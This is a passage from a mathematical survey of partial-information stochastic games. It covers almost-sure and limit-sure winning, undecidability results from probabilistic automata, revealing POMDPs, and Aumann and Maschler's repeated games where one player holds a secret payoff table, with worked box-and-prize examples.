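which is about one in a thousand for ten guesses and one in a million for twenty. The player therefore wins almost surely, after two guesses on average. A biased coin would also do, as long as both sides can come up.

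The coin works because the opponent can't see the result before hiding the prize. Suppose the player had to write down its guess first. An opponent who could read the guess would always use the other box, and the player would never win. If the opponent couldn't read it, writing it down would change nothing. What the opponent sees can therefore affect whether the player wins almost surely, but it doesn't affect sure winning.

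Randomising does not help with safety objectives. An unsafe play reaches an unsafe state after finitely many rounds, so if a randomised strategy allows that play, the random choices leading to that state have positive probability. A strategy that is not sure winning is therefore not almost-sure winning. Chatterjee and Doyen note in their survey that even limit-sure winning is no easier. If the player has no sure win, the opponent can force an unsafe state in the knowledge game within some number $N$ of rounds. In the original game with $n$ states, an opponent who picks every transition at random then produces an unsafe play with probability at least $n^{-N}$, whatever the player does.

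A player without an opponent gains nothing from choosing at random either. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves this for POMDPs, decision processes in which chance picks the next state. A randomised strategy amounts to making all the coin tosses in advance and then following the pure strategy they determine. Its chance of winning is the average over those pure strategies, so at least one of them does as well. For example, if chance hides the prize by a fair toss in every round, always opening box A is as good as guessing at random. The argument fails against an opponent, who can choose a different reply to each pure strategy. Every fixed sequence of guesses loses to some sequence of hiding places, but guessing by coin toss wins with probability 1 against any such sequence.

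### A coin and a memory

Some games require the player to use memory as well as randomness. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the player has no sure win but can win with probability 1. At one observation, it must choose between two moves at random, as in the box game. At another, the one move it must make depends on the previous observation.

A box game with a door has the same features. The player has to push the door on the way in and pull it on the way out with the prize, but the door looks the same both times. The wrong action drops the player through a trapdoor for good. Choosing by coin toss would eventually be fatal, so the player has to remember whether it already has the prize. Its knowledge set is enough to tell the two passes apart, because it contains different states on the way in and on the way out.

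### Pairing what the player knows with what is true

The knowledge game that decides sure wins gives the wrong answer for the moving prize because it lets the opponent place the prize after hearing the guess. This delay doesn't affect whether the player has a sure win, but it removes everything the player could gain by choosing at random.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add the true state to the position, making it a pair $(s, \ell)$, where $s$ is the player's knowledge set and $\ell$ is a state in $s$. A move $\sigma$ takes $(s, \ell)$ to $(s', \ell')$ if some $\sigma$-transition leads from $\ell$ to $\ell'$ and $s'$ is the player's knowledge set updated with the observation at $\ell'$. In this new game, the opponent has to commit to $A$ or $B$ before the player guesses. A game with ten states has at most 5,120 such pairs, compared with 1,023 knowledge sets.

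A player who could read the whole pair would know where the prize is, so the construction restricts the player's strategies. Two positions are equivalent if they have the same knowledge set. If two histories have the same moves and equivalent positions at every step, the player must use the same distribution over moves after both. With this restriction, the player has the same chance of winning in both games.

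For a visible Büchi objective, the algorithm works with two sets of positions. $Y$ contains the positions it has not yet ruled out, and $X$ those from which it has found a way to make progress towards a target. A move is safe at a position if it leads only into $Y$ from that position and from every equivalent one. The formula is

$$\nu Y.\, \mu X.\, \big(\mathsf{Apre}(Y,X) \lor (B \land \mathsf{Spre}(Y))\big).$$

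$B$ is the set of target positions, and $\mathsf{Spre}(Y)$ contains the positions in $Y$ that have a safe move. $\mathsf{Apre}(Y,X)$ contains the positions in $Y$ from which some safe move is certain to lead into $X$. The symbol $\mu$ stands for an inner loop that starts with an empty $X$ and adds positions until nothing changes, and $\nu$ stands for an outer loop that starts with every position in $Y$, discards those the inner loop did not reach, and repeats.

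A move has to be safe from every position that looks the same to the player, but it only has to make progress from the true position. The player can't tell which safe move makes progress, but if it chooses among all the safe moves at random, it will sometimes choose one that does.

In the game with the moving prize, the inner loop starts with *found*. It then adds the positions where the prize is in A and in B, because guess $a$ wins in the first and guess $b$ wins in the second, and then it adds the start. Both guesses are safe because a miss only leads back to the start, so the outer loop discards nothing and the player wins almost surely.

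If a single miss ends the game, the first pass discards *missed*. In the second pass, neither guess is safe any more, because each leads to *missed* from one of the two hiding places. Only *found* remains, so the player cannot win almost surely from the start.

The winning strategy chooses uniformly among the safe moves and needs only the knowledge set as memory. In a game with $m$ moves and $z$ winning positions, it reaches a target within $z$ rounds with probability at least $r = m^{-z}$. The probability that it has not reached a target after $kz$ rounds is at most $(1-r)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Since $r$ can be extremely small, a player who wins with probability 1 may still wait a very long time.

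The algorithm takes time quadratic in the number of positions, and therefore exponential in the size of the original game. No algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. The game in which the player has to announce the memory contents of a Turing machine can be used to prove this for almost-sure winning too, because if the player announces a false symbol with positive probability, the opponent catches it with positive probability for some choice of monitored cell.

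Hidden Büchi objectives need no extra automaton when some transitions can be random. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, recall a reduction that gives every visit to the target a fixed chance of ending the game with a win. The new game ends with probability 1 exactly when the player's strategy would, with probability 1, visit the target infinitely often in the original game. The player then only has to reach the end of the game, which the reduction can make visible.

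### When the knowledge set is too little to remember

A player who cannot choose at random can still win almost surely if the game itself involves chance, but may need more memory than the knowledge set. Chatterjee and Doyen show this with an example that resembles a search for a prize in one of two boxes. The opponent hides the prize and never moves it. When the player tries the right box, the lid sticks half the time, and a box with a stuck lid looks the same as an empty one.

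The knowledge set remains $\{A,B\}$ after any number of failures, so a pure strategy that depends only on this set tries the same box forever and may never win. Alternating between the boxes wins with probability 1, because every second attempt is at the right box, but the player must remember which box it tried last.

Chatterjee and Doyen solve such games by adding an obligation set, much like the overdue set for hidden Büchi objectives. This set contains the possible states for which the player has not created a chance of reaching the target since the last reset. The player wins almost surely if it can empty the set infinitely often. The resulting game has perfect information and at most $3^n$ positions. Deciding whether a pure strategy can win almost surely is EXPTIME-complete.

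The same difficulty affects players who randomise but can't see their own moves. Such a player sets the odds, and an outside mechanism draws and plays the move without revealing it. Chatterjee and Doyen proved that knowledge sets are not enough memory for these players, contrary to what earlier papers had assumed or claimed. They did this by showing that, for almost-sure reachability, an algorithm can convert the problem for these players into the problem for pure strategies, and back, in polynomial time.

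The table gives the memory a player may need to reach a target almost surely. A "tower" is a power such as $2^{2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}$ whose height grows with the size of the game. A tower of five twos equals a number with 19,729 digits.

| Kind of strategy | Only the player has partial sight | Only the opponent has partial sight | Both have partial sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, player sees its own moves | knowledge set | none | exponential, based on knowledge sets |
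| Randomised, player does not see its own moves | exponential, more than the knowledge set | none | at least a tower |
| Pure | exponential, more than the knowledge set | a tower | at least a tower |

Better sight can make a strategy much larger. A player who sees everything, and whose opponent does not, can win from more states than a player with partial sight. But if it may not randomise, it may need memory the size of a tower of exponentials to do so, even though it could win with no memory if it randomised.

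### Getting as close to certainty as one likes

The one-guess box game with listening has no almost-sure win if the rattle sometimes comes from the wrong box. Suppose each rattle independently comes from the right box with probability 99%. A player who listens once and guesses accordingly is wrong 1% of the time, while one who listens three times and goes with the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

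The player can make the chance of error as small as it likes by listening longer, so it has a limit-sure win. But it has to guess after some finite number of rattles, and all of them could have been wrong, so no single strategy wins with probability 1.

Now suppose the rattle is right only half the time. Listening is then useless, and the player can't guarantee winning with probability above one half. The graph, the possible observations and the knowledge sets are the same as before, so no method that uses only which events are possible can decide limit-sure winning. Almost-sure reachability, by contrast, depends only on which transitions have positive probability.

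To decide limit-sure winning, an algorithm would have to track beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states. A finite game can lead to infinitely many beliefs, so methods based on a finite list of knowledge sets no longer apply. This does not by itself make the problem undecidable, since algorithms solve many problems about infinite sets.

### Where undecidability comes from

The undecidability proofs start from probabilistic automata. Each has finitely many states, reads a word one letter at a time and moves to a random next state with odds that depend on the letter. It is a decision process in which the player sees nothing and the letters are the player's moves, so a pure strategy is a word chosen in advance.

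Chatterjee and Doyen's survey traces the undecidability results for games to two theorems about probabilistic automata. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so limit-sure reachability is undecidable. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved in 2008 that no algorithm can decide whether some infinite word satisfies a co-Büchi condition with probability 1, so almost-sure winning is undecidable for co-Büchi objectives.

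A game with endless rounds shows how difficulty about limit-sure winning can carry over to almost-sure winning. Suppose the box game with the unreliable rattle starts afresh after every guess, and the player has to be right infinitely often but wrong only finitely often. In round $n$, it can listen until its chance of error is at most $2^{-n}$. The probability that it makes no mistake from round $n$ on is then at least

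$$\prod_{i=n}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-i}\right),$$

which is about 94% from round 5 and 99.8% from round 10. This tends to 1, so the player makes only finitely many mistakes with probability 1. A player who listened the same number of times in every round would have a fixed chance of error each time, and would go on making mistakes forever.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind, then replaces the listening with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton. In each round, the player feeds the automaton a word and then stops, and the stop is right if the automaton is in an accepting state. The player can win almost surely if and only if the automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An algorithm that decided who wins this game would therefore also decide the problem that Gimbert and Oualhadj proved undecidable. The objective needs only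 three priorities: 1 for a wrong stop, 2 for a right one and 3 for everything else.

All these constructions use random transitions, whereas the basic game on a graph has none. In *Randomness for Free*, Chatterjee and colleagues show that two players can produce the randomness themselves. Suppose that chance should lead to $x$ with probability $\tfrac13$ and to $y$ with probability $\tfrac23$. Their method lists the successors as $(x, y, y)$, numbered 0 to 2. The opponent secretly picks a number $i$ from 0 to 2, the player picks a number $j$, and the game goes to the successor numbered

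$$(i + j) \bmod 3.$$

If the player picks its number uniformly at random, every entry has probability $\tfrac13$ whatever the opponent does. The opponent can ensure the same odds by picking at random too, so neither side can do better than with real dice. This holds only if the player can't see $i$, since otherwise it could choose the outcome.

The replacement must not reveal anything else, so Chatterjee and colleagues use the same range of numbers at every random state, although this can make the game exponentially larger. Building each probability from fair coin tosses could reveal more, because two tosses are always enough for a probability of $\tfrac14$, while a probability of $\tfrac13$ sometimes needs more. A player who counted the rounds could then distinguish states that should look alike.

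It follows that deciding whether the player has a randomized strategy that almost surely wins a co-Büchi objective is undecidable, even if there are no random transitions, the opponent sees everything and the objective is visible. This settled a question the 2007 paper had left open. Randomizing lets the player win more of these games than pure strategies do, but deciding whether the player has a winning pure strategy is EXPTIME-complete.

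The table collects the results. The last column concerns the value, the highest probability of winning that the player can guarantee or approach.

| Objective | Almost-sure win, opponent sees everything | Almost-sure win, both have partial sight | Limit-sure win, either case | Is the value at least a given number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
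| Reachability or Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete if players see their own moves | undecidable | undecidable |
| Co-Büchi or parity | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The class 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$ steps. The table limits its 2EXPTIME entry to games where players see their own moves, because the published proof for the other case relied on the false claim about knowledge sets. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) still lists almost-sure reachability and Büchi as open when both sides have partial sight. In its model, players act only on their observations, without a record of their moves.

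Latha and colleagues also extend the table to robust POMDPs, decision processes whose exact probabilities are unknown. For example, an engineer may know only that a sensor fails between 1% and 3% of the time. The model treats the environment as an opponent that can pick any rate in that range and change it every round. They prove that robust POMDPs and games with partial sight and random transitions can be translated into each other in polynomial time, provided the environment can choose separately for each state and move, and each range has finitely many corners. Under these conditions, designing a controller for uncertain probabilities is as hard as solving these games, and undecidable in the same cases.

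### Limits on memory

In the game with endless rounds, the player must count ever longer runs of rattles, so it needs infinite memory, which no real controller has. If the player may use only finite memory, almost-sure winning becomes decidable again for every parity objective. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that the problem is then EXPTIME-complete for decision processes. Chatterjee, Doyen, Nain and Vardi proved the same in 2014 for games with random transitions in which the opponent sees everything.

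A "no" from such an algorithm means only that no finite-memory strategy wins. For the game with endless rounds, it would return "no" even though the player can win almost surely.

Limit-sure winning and the value remain undecidable even when strategies are limited to finite memory. The one-guess game with the unreliable rattle suggests why this restriction helps so little. For any margin of error, a fixed number of rattles is enough, so each of the strategies that approach certainty already has finite memory.

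### Revealing the state now and then

Requiring the player's uncertainty to keep disappearing can also restore decidability. Belly and colleagues study decision processes with two versions of this condition. In a weakly revealing process, whatever the player does, its knowledge set shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. In a strongly revealing process, each time the game enters a state, the player has some chance of learning for certain which state it is. This stronger condition also makes it possible to approximate long-run averages.

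A small change makes the unreliable rattle strongly revealing. In the new version, the player sees how its guess turns out and, one time in a hundred, hears an unmistakable knock from the right box. It can wait for the knock before guessing, so it wins almost surely (with probability 1) rather than only limit-surely.

Revelations also allow a knowledge set to have a single priority when the parity objective is hidden. Belly and colleagues give each set the most important priority among its states, which is the smallest if the smallest recurring priority decides the winner. With enough revelations and a suitable strategy, a play that returns to a knowledge set infinitely often also visits every state in it infinitely often, so the smallest priority is the right one to use.

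For strongly revealing processes, this makes almost-sure winning EXPTIME-complete for every parity objective. For weakly revealing ones, it works if the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, which covers Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, the problem is undecidable, again because of the game with endless rounds. One can add a small chance that each round visibly starts over, so that the state keeps becoming known, but the player can still gather evidence within a round for as long as it needs.

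Weak revelations may also be rare. Belly and colleagues describe a process with $n + 2$ states in which none can occur during the first $2^n - 2$ steps, which is more than a million steps for 22 states. An algorithm can inspect each transition to check in polynomial time whether a process is strongly revealing, but checking whether it is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete.

Asadi and colleagues extended the results for strongly revealing processes to the other two questions. They prove that limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide, and that an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as desired in exponential time. Without the strongly revealing restriction, no algorithm can even approximate the value. Their method first finds the states from which a player who knows the current state can win almost surely. The value is the highest probability the player can achieve of reaching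 one of those states and knowing that it is there.

These results can also help with processes that reveal nothing. One can make every transition reveal the state with a small probability, then solve the modified process. The extra signals can only help the player, so a player with no almost-sure win in the modified process has none in the original. Belly and colleagues suggest first solving the process with every state visible, which takes polynomial time, and adding occasional revelations only if the answer is "yes". If both tests answer "yes", the original question remains open.

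They also compared their exact algorithm with three standard reinforcement-learning methods on a game much like the one with the rattle, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The learned strategies did worse over 500 simulated runs. However, training lasted only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the result is little evidence of how well these methods could do with longer training.

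Occasional revelations help less against an opponent. Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure winning with a co-Büchi objective remains undecidable in strongly revealing games with two players. They point to a stronger condition, studied by Berwanger and Mathew in 2017, under which parity games are decidable. This condition guarantees that the state will be revealed within a fixed number of rounds, rather than only with some probability.

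### One secret, fixed at the start

The problem is also decidable if the player sees every state and lacks only one fact, which never changes. In a multiple-environment decision process, several sets of transition probabilities share the same states and moves. One set applies throughout, but the player does not know which. For example, a delivery robot might know the map of a building but not whether the lift is reliable or often sticks.

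*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) shows that almost-sure winning is PSPACE-complete in these processes for reachability, safety and parity objectives. The player's knowledge is the set of environments it has not yet ruled out. It rules one out when it sees a transition that is impossible there. Since the true environment never changes, this set can only shrink, and with $k$ environments it does so at most $k-1$ times. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem in stages, one for each set of remaining environments.

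Pure strategies are enough for both almost-sure and limit-sure winning in these processes. The one-guess game with the unreliable rattle is one such process, with one environment for each hiding place. No rattle rules out a box, so the set of possible environments stays the same however long the player listens, even as the evidence for one of them becomes overwhelming.

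## How should probabilities about the hidden win condition guide play?

A player who wants the highest average payoff can rely on evidence that only makes one box more likely, such as a long run of unreliable rattles from box A, but a player who needs a sure win can't. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the average payoff is the probability of winning.

### Learning from an opponent's move

Suppose the player assigns probability $p_k$ to the possible goal $k$. An opponent who knows the goal makes the move $s$ with probability $x_k(s)$ when that goal is $k$. Once the player sees $s$, Bayes' rule replaces $p_k$ with

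$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\, x_k(s)}{\sum_j p_j\, x_j(s)}.$$

For example, a prize is equally likely to be in vault A or vault B, and a guard who knows where it is stands in front of vault A. The player's conclusion should depend on how guards behave.

| Guard stands at A when the prize is in A | Guard stands at A when the prize is in B | Belief in A after seeing the guard there |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
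| 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |

The same sight can count for vault A, against it, or not at all, depending on the guard's strategy. The rules of the game supplied the two percentages for the rattle, but here the percentages depend on that strategy, which the rules leave open. Renault (2018) points out in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that the player needs to know the strategy to compute its belief. Bayes' rule therefore requires the opponent's strategy as well as probabilities for the goals. Game theorists usually assume that the opponent plays optimally, but an opponent who does something else can mislead a player who relies on this assumption.

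If the player knows the guard's strategy, whatever it is, seeing where the guard stands may change the player's belief, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the old one. In the first row, the guard stands at A 60% of the time, which raises the belief to 67%, and at B 40% of the time, which lowers it to 25%. The average is $0.6 \times \tfrac23 + 0.4 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, which is where the belief started. Mathematicians call a random sequence with this property a martingale.

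### One secret, many rounds

If the guard has to use its secret only once, it has no reason to care what it gives away, but over many rounds it does. Aumann and Maschler studied this problem in a 1968 report of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

In their model, chance draws one of several payoff tables with known probabilities and shows it to only one player. That table applies in every round. The informed player picks a row while the uninformed player picks a column, and the uninformed player pays the entry where they meet. Both then see the row and the column, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payment, so it can't identify the table from its losses. Both players care about the long-run average payment. Renault compares this game to traders bargaining over an asset whose value only becomes known at the end.

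The informed player cannot use its information without revealing some of it through its choice of rows. As a baseline, suppose it ignores the information. With two tables $A$ and $B$, where $A$ has probability $p$, the game is then equivalent to playing on the average table $pA + (1-p)B$. Let $u(p)$ be the value of that table, the highest average payment the informed player can guarantee when it may randomise.

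### Hide, reveal, or reveal a little

Three small games, all with even odds at the start, show what the informed player should do with its secret. The first has the tables

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the informed player ignores the table and plays the top row with probability $x$, it earns at least the smaller of $xp$ and $(1-x)(1-p)$. Choosing $x = 1-p$ makes the two equal and gives

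$$u(p) = p(1-p),$$

which is $\tfrac14$ at even odds. It could instead play top under $A$ and bottom under $B$, which would earn $\tfrac12$ on average in the first round. But the uninformed player would then know the table and pick the column of zeros forever after. Over a long game, hiding is better.

Now make every payment negative:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

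The value without the information becomes $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, a loss of $\tfrac14$ per round at even odds. An informed player who uses what it knows can always pick the row of zeros, which is the bottom row under $A$ and the top row under $B$. This gives the table away in the first round, but the uninformed player can do nothing with it, and the informed player never loses anything. (Renault's version swaps the two tables, which doesn't change the answer.)

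In the third game, neither extreme works:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the informed player hides the table, the uninformed player picks the right-hand column, where the payments average 0 when $A$ and $B$ are equally likely. If the informed player reveals the table, the uninformed player picks the middle column under $A$ and the left column under $B$, and again pays 0.

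The best strategy is to reveal a little. Under $A$, the informed player picks the top row with probability $\tfrac34$, and under $B$ with probability $\tfrac14$. It then plays the row it picked in every round. A player who sees the top row raises its belief in $A$ from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$. Its expected payments in the three columns are then

$$\tfrac34\,(4,\,0,\,2) + \tfrac14\,(0,\,4,\,-2) = (3,\,1,\,1),$$

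so it pays at least 1 on average whatever it does. The bottom row lowers the belief to $\tfrac14$ and gives $(1, 3, 1)$, which also guarantees 1.

The informed player must keep to this strategy even while losing. When the table is $A$, the informed player picks the bottom row a quarter of the time, and may then lose 2 in every round if the uninformed player sticks to the right-hand column. Switching to the top row would reveal the table. Accepting this loss makes the gains in the other cases possible, because if the informed player picked the bottom row only when the table was $B$, that choice would also reveal the table.

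| Game | $u(p)$ | Hide, at even odds | Reveal, at even odds | Best in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $p(1-p)$ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by hiding |
| Second | $-p(1-p)$ | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing |
| Third | $\min(4p,\; 4-4p,\; \lvert 4p-2\rvert)$ | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing a little |

### The smallest concave function above u

All three answers follow from the graph of $u$. In the third game, the graph has peaks of height 1 at $p = \tfrac14$ and $p = \tfrac34$, with a dip to 0 between them. The informed player moves the belief from the bottom of the dip to one of the peaks, and so earns 1, the height of the line joining them.

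It can do this for any beliefs that average to the starting one. Suppose it wants the belief to become $q_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, where $\sum_s \lambda_s q_s = p$. It only has to send the signal $s$ with probability

$$x_k(s) = \frac{\lambda_s\, q_s^k}{p^k}$$

when the table is $k$. Here $p^k$ and $q_s^k$ are the probabilities of table $k$ before and after the signal. In the third game, the formula gives $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$ for the top row under $A$, as above. A few early choices of rows can serve as the signal, and what they cost doesn't matter in a long game.

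After the signal, the informed player hides everything else and earns $u(q_s)$ per round, so the most it can earn this way is the maximum of the average $\sum_s \lambda_s u(q_s)$. As a function of $p$, this maximum is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$, which Aumann and Maschler wrote $\operatorname{cav} u$. (A function is concave if no straight line joining two points on its graph rises above the graph.) In the first game, $u$ is already concave, so splitting the belief gains nothing. In the second, $u$ is 0 at both endpoints and negative between them, so $\operatorname{cav} u$ is the line joining the endpoints.

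Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is exactly $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$. The informed player cannot do better by revealing its secret slowly, because the total movement in belief is limited. The expected sum of the squared changes in the probability of $A$ over the whole game is at most $p(1-p)$. At even odds this limit is $\tfrac14$, and a full revelation uses all of it by moving the belief by $\tfrac12$. The third game's signal uses a quarter of it.

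The belief must therefore settle down. By Bayes' rule, it stops changing only when the informed player chooses each row with about the same probability under every table. From then on, the informed player is effectively ignoring its information, so the uninformed player can limit the informed player's payoff to about $u(q)$, where $q$ is the final belief. The possible final beliefs average to $p$, so the average of $u$ over them can't exceed $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$.

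Renault's version of the proof also bounds the advantage in a game of $T$ rounds. If $M$ is the largest payment in absolute value, the value $v_T(p)$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) \;\le\; v_T(p) \;\le\; \operatorname{cav} u(p) + \frac{M}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_k \sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)}.$$

For the first game at even odds, the upper bound is $\tfrac14 + 1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000. The value is $\tfrac12$ for one round and $\tfrac38$ for two, because in the two-round game the informed player hides its secret in the first round and uses it in the second, when the opponent has no later round in which to exploit what it reveals.

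### How the uninformed player limits its loss

The argument about settling beliefs shows that every strategy of the informed player has a good reply, but the uninformed player must know the strategy to compute its belief and find that reply. To be safe against an opponent it can't predict, it has to do without beliefs. Blackwell published the necessary theory in 1956, and Kohlberg used it in 1975 to construct an optimal strategy.

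After every round, the uninformed player can look up what it would have paid under each table. It keeps one running average for $A$ and one for $B$, although only one of them is real, and tries to keep both below fixed caps $l_A$ and $l_B$. To find the caps, it draws a straight line that touches $\operatorname{cav} u$ at the starting belief $p$ and is nowhere below it. The heights of that line at the two ends, where $A$ is certain and where $B$ is certain, are $l_A$ and $l_B$. If both averages stay under their caps, the expected loss is at most

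$$p\, l_A + (1-p)\, l_B = \operatorname{cav} u(p).$$

In the first game at even odds, the line is flat and both caps are $\tfrac14$. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the amounts by which the two averages exceed $\tfrac14$, counting 0 for an average below it. When at least one is positive, the player picks the left column with probability

$$\frac{e_B}{e_A + e_B}.$$

If the averages are 0.35 and 0.30, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, and the player goes left one time in three. The left column is harmful only under $A$ and the right column only under $B$, so the player more often picks the column that is harmless under the table whose average is further over its cap. When neither average is over its cap, the player may pick any column.

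Blackwell's theorem gives a simple test for whether the player can reach such targets. For a convex target, such as a pair of caps, the player only needs a good reply to each fixed mix of rows the opponent could announce. Suppose the informed player announced that it would play the top row with probability $x$. The uninformed player could go left with probability $1-x$ and pay $x(1-x)$ under either table, which is at most $\tfrac14$. The theorem turns these replies into one strategy that works without any announcement. The expected distance from the target after $T$ rounds is at most $2M/\sqrt{T}$, where $M$ now bounds the length of the vector of payments. In the first game, this bound is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

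### The price of not seeing payments

The first game also shows how much the uninformed player loses because the payments are hidden. If it could see them, it could pick the left column until it first had to pay, then switch to the right for good. A payment in the left column is possible only under $A$, where the right column is free. The player would therefore lose at most 1 in total, so its average loss would tend to 0.

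| What the uninformed player sees after each round | Long-run loss per round |
|---|---|
| The row and the payment | 0 |
| The row only | 1/4 |
| Neither | 1/2 |

In the last case, the informed player can use its private information in every round without revealing it. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers all the cases between the last two lines, where the uninformed player receives some signal about the opponent's move. The long-run value is still the smallest concave function above $u$, but $u$ is now calculated with the informed player free to act differently under different tables as long as the signals look the same.

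The first line of the table reflects a general result. Baños, and later Megiddo in *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players*, showed that a player with no probabilities for the payoff tables can still secure the value of the true table in the long run if it learns its own payoffs. Probabilities about the win condition matter most when the player never learns its payoffs.

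### When only the long run counts

Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives have no payments per round, so the uninformed player has no running averages to control. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) study payoffs that stay the same when finitely many moves change. These include the three objectives above but not reachability or safety. They prove that the informed player can still guarantee $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$ and no more, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the uninformed player may not be able to hold the payoff down to that level.

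In their example, retold here with buttons, two players take turns choosing whether to press a button. The informed player's payment depends on which players press infinitely often.

| | Under table 1 | Under table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The uninformed player presses infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only the informed player does | −2 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

When the two tables are equally likely, the informed player can guarantee an expected payment of $\tfrac14$. If the table is table 2, it tosses a coin and presses forever on heads, which earns at least 1. In all other cases it never presses. In those cases, the uninformed player's belief in table 1 is $\tfrac23$, and the expected payment is 0 whether or not the uninformed player presses. Table 2 and heads occur together with probability $\tfrac14$, so the overall expected payment is at least $\tfrac14$.

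But no strategy of the uninformed player keeps the payment below $\tfrac12$. An informed player who knows that strategy can wait to press until it can predict, with very little risk of error, whether the uninformed player would go on pressing forever if the informed player never pressed. If so, the informed player never presses, and the payments of −1 and 2 average $\tfrac12$. If not, it presses forever under table 2 only, earning at least 1 there and 0 under table 1, which again averages at least $\tfrac12$. The game has no value, because each player's guarantee depends on who has to commit first.

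The same can happen with ordinary average payments when both players have secrets. Renault gives an example by Mertens and Zamir in which one player can guarantee only $-\tfrac14$, while the other can't hold the payment below 0.

### Solving a short game exactly

A game with a known end requires exact calculation, since a player gains by using its secret in the last rounds. The sequence form, which Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found in 1994, gives a far smaller description of the game than a table of both players' pure strategies. In such a table, a player with 20 decision points and two moves at each has $2^{20}$ pure strategies, about a million.

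Instead of listing whole strategies, a player can give a weight to each sequence of its own moves, together with the observations that separate the decision points. The weight is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes those moves. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at every decision point, the weights of the possible continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. A player with 20 decision points and two moves at each needs only 41 weights.

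The weights make the problem linear. The probability of a complete play is the product of the chance moves' probabilities and the two players' weights, so if the opponent's weights are fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the player's own weights. It would not be linear in the probabilities of single moves, because those would have to be multiplied together. Finding the opponent's best reply is also a linear problem, and linear programming duality combines the two into a single linear program.

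For one round of the first game, the weights $x_{A,\text{top}}$ and $x_{B,\text{bottom}}$ are the probabilities of the top row under $A$ and the bottom row under $B$. The program is to maximise $v$ subject to

$$v \le p\, x_{A,\text{top}}, \qquad v \le (1-p)\, x_{B,\text{bottom}},$$

with the row probabilities under each table adding up to 1. The two conditions cover the uninformed player's two columns. Both weights should be 1, which gives $v = \min(p, 1-p)$, or $\tfrac12$ at even odds.

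Koller and Pfeffer's *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* implements the method in a working system called Gala. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, and in their tests it appeared to be a small polynomial. This polynomial bound is why several problems that are NP-complete for pure strategies become tractable when players may randomise.

The method requires perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets its own earlier moves or what it saw. Suppose a player forgot whether it had played top or bottom in the first round. It would have to use the same probabilities in the second round after both, so

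$$\frac{x_{\text{top, top}}}{x_{\text{top}}} = \frac{x_{\text{bottom, top}}}{x_{\text{bottom}}}.$$

That condition on ratios is not linear, and the program no longer describes the player's real options.

A polynomial in the size of the tree can still be huge. In the first game, $T$ rounds allow $2 \times 4^T$ plays, about two million for ten rounds and two trillion for twenty. For long games, using $\operatorname{cav} u$ is a much quicker way to get an approximate answer, although finding the best way to split a belief can itself be hard. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) treats this as a non-convex optimisation problem, in which a search that only moves uphill can stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

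*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that, with $k$ possible tables, the informed player can play optimally by randomising among at most $k$ actions at a time, and the uninformed player among at most $k+1$. Programs can use these limits to solve large games of pursuit and deception, including models of football plays.

### Should a player rely on a prior?

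Everything above assumes that both players know the prior, meaning the odds that chance drew each possible table. In a card game, these odds come from the shuffle and nobody disputes them, but when the secret is a rival's costs or an opponent's goal, they may be little more than a guess.

The first game shows what a wrong guess costs. If the uninformed player plans for probability $p$, the line that touches $p(1-p)$ at that point gives the caps $l_A = (1-p)^2$ and $l_B = p^2$. If the true probability of $A$ is $q$, its guaranteed limit on the expected loss is

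$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right is what a player with the correct prior could guarantee. The second is the price of the error.

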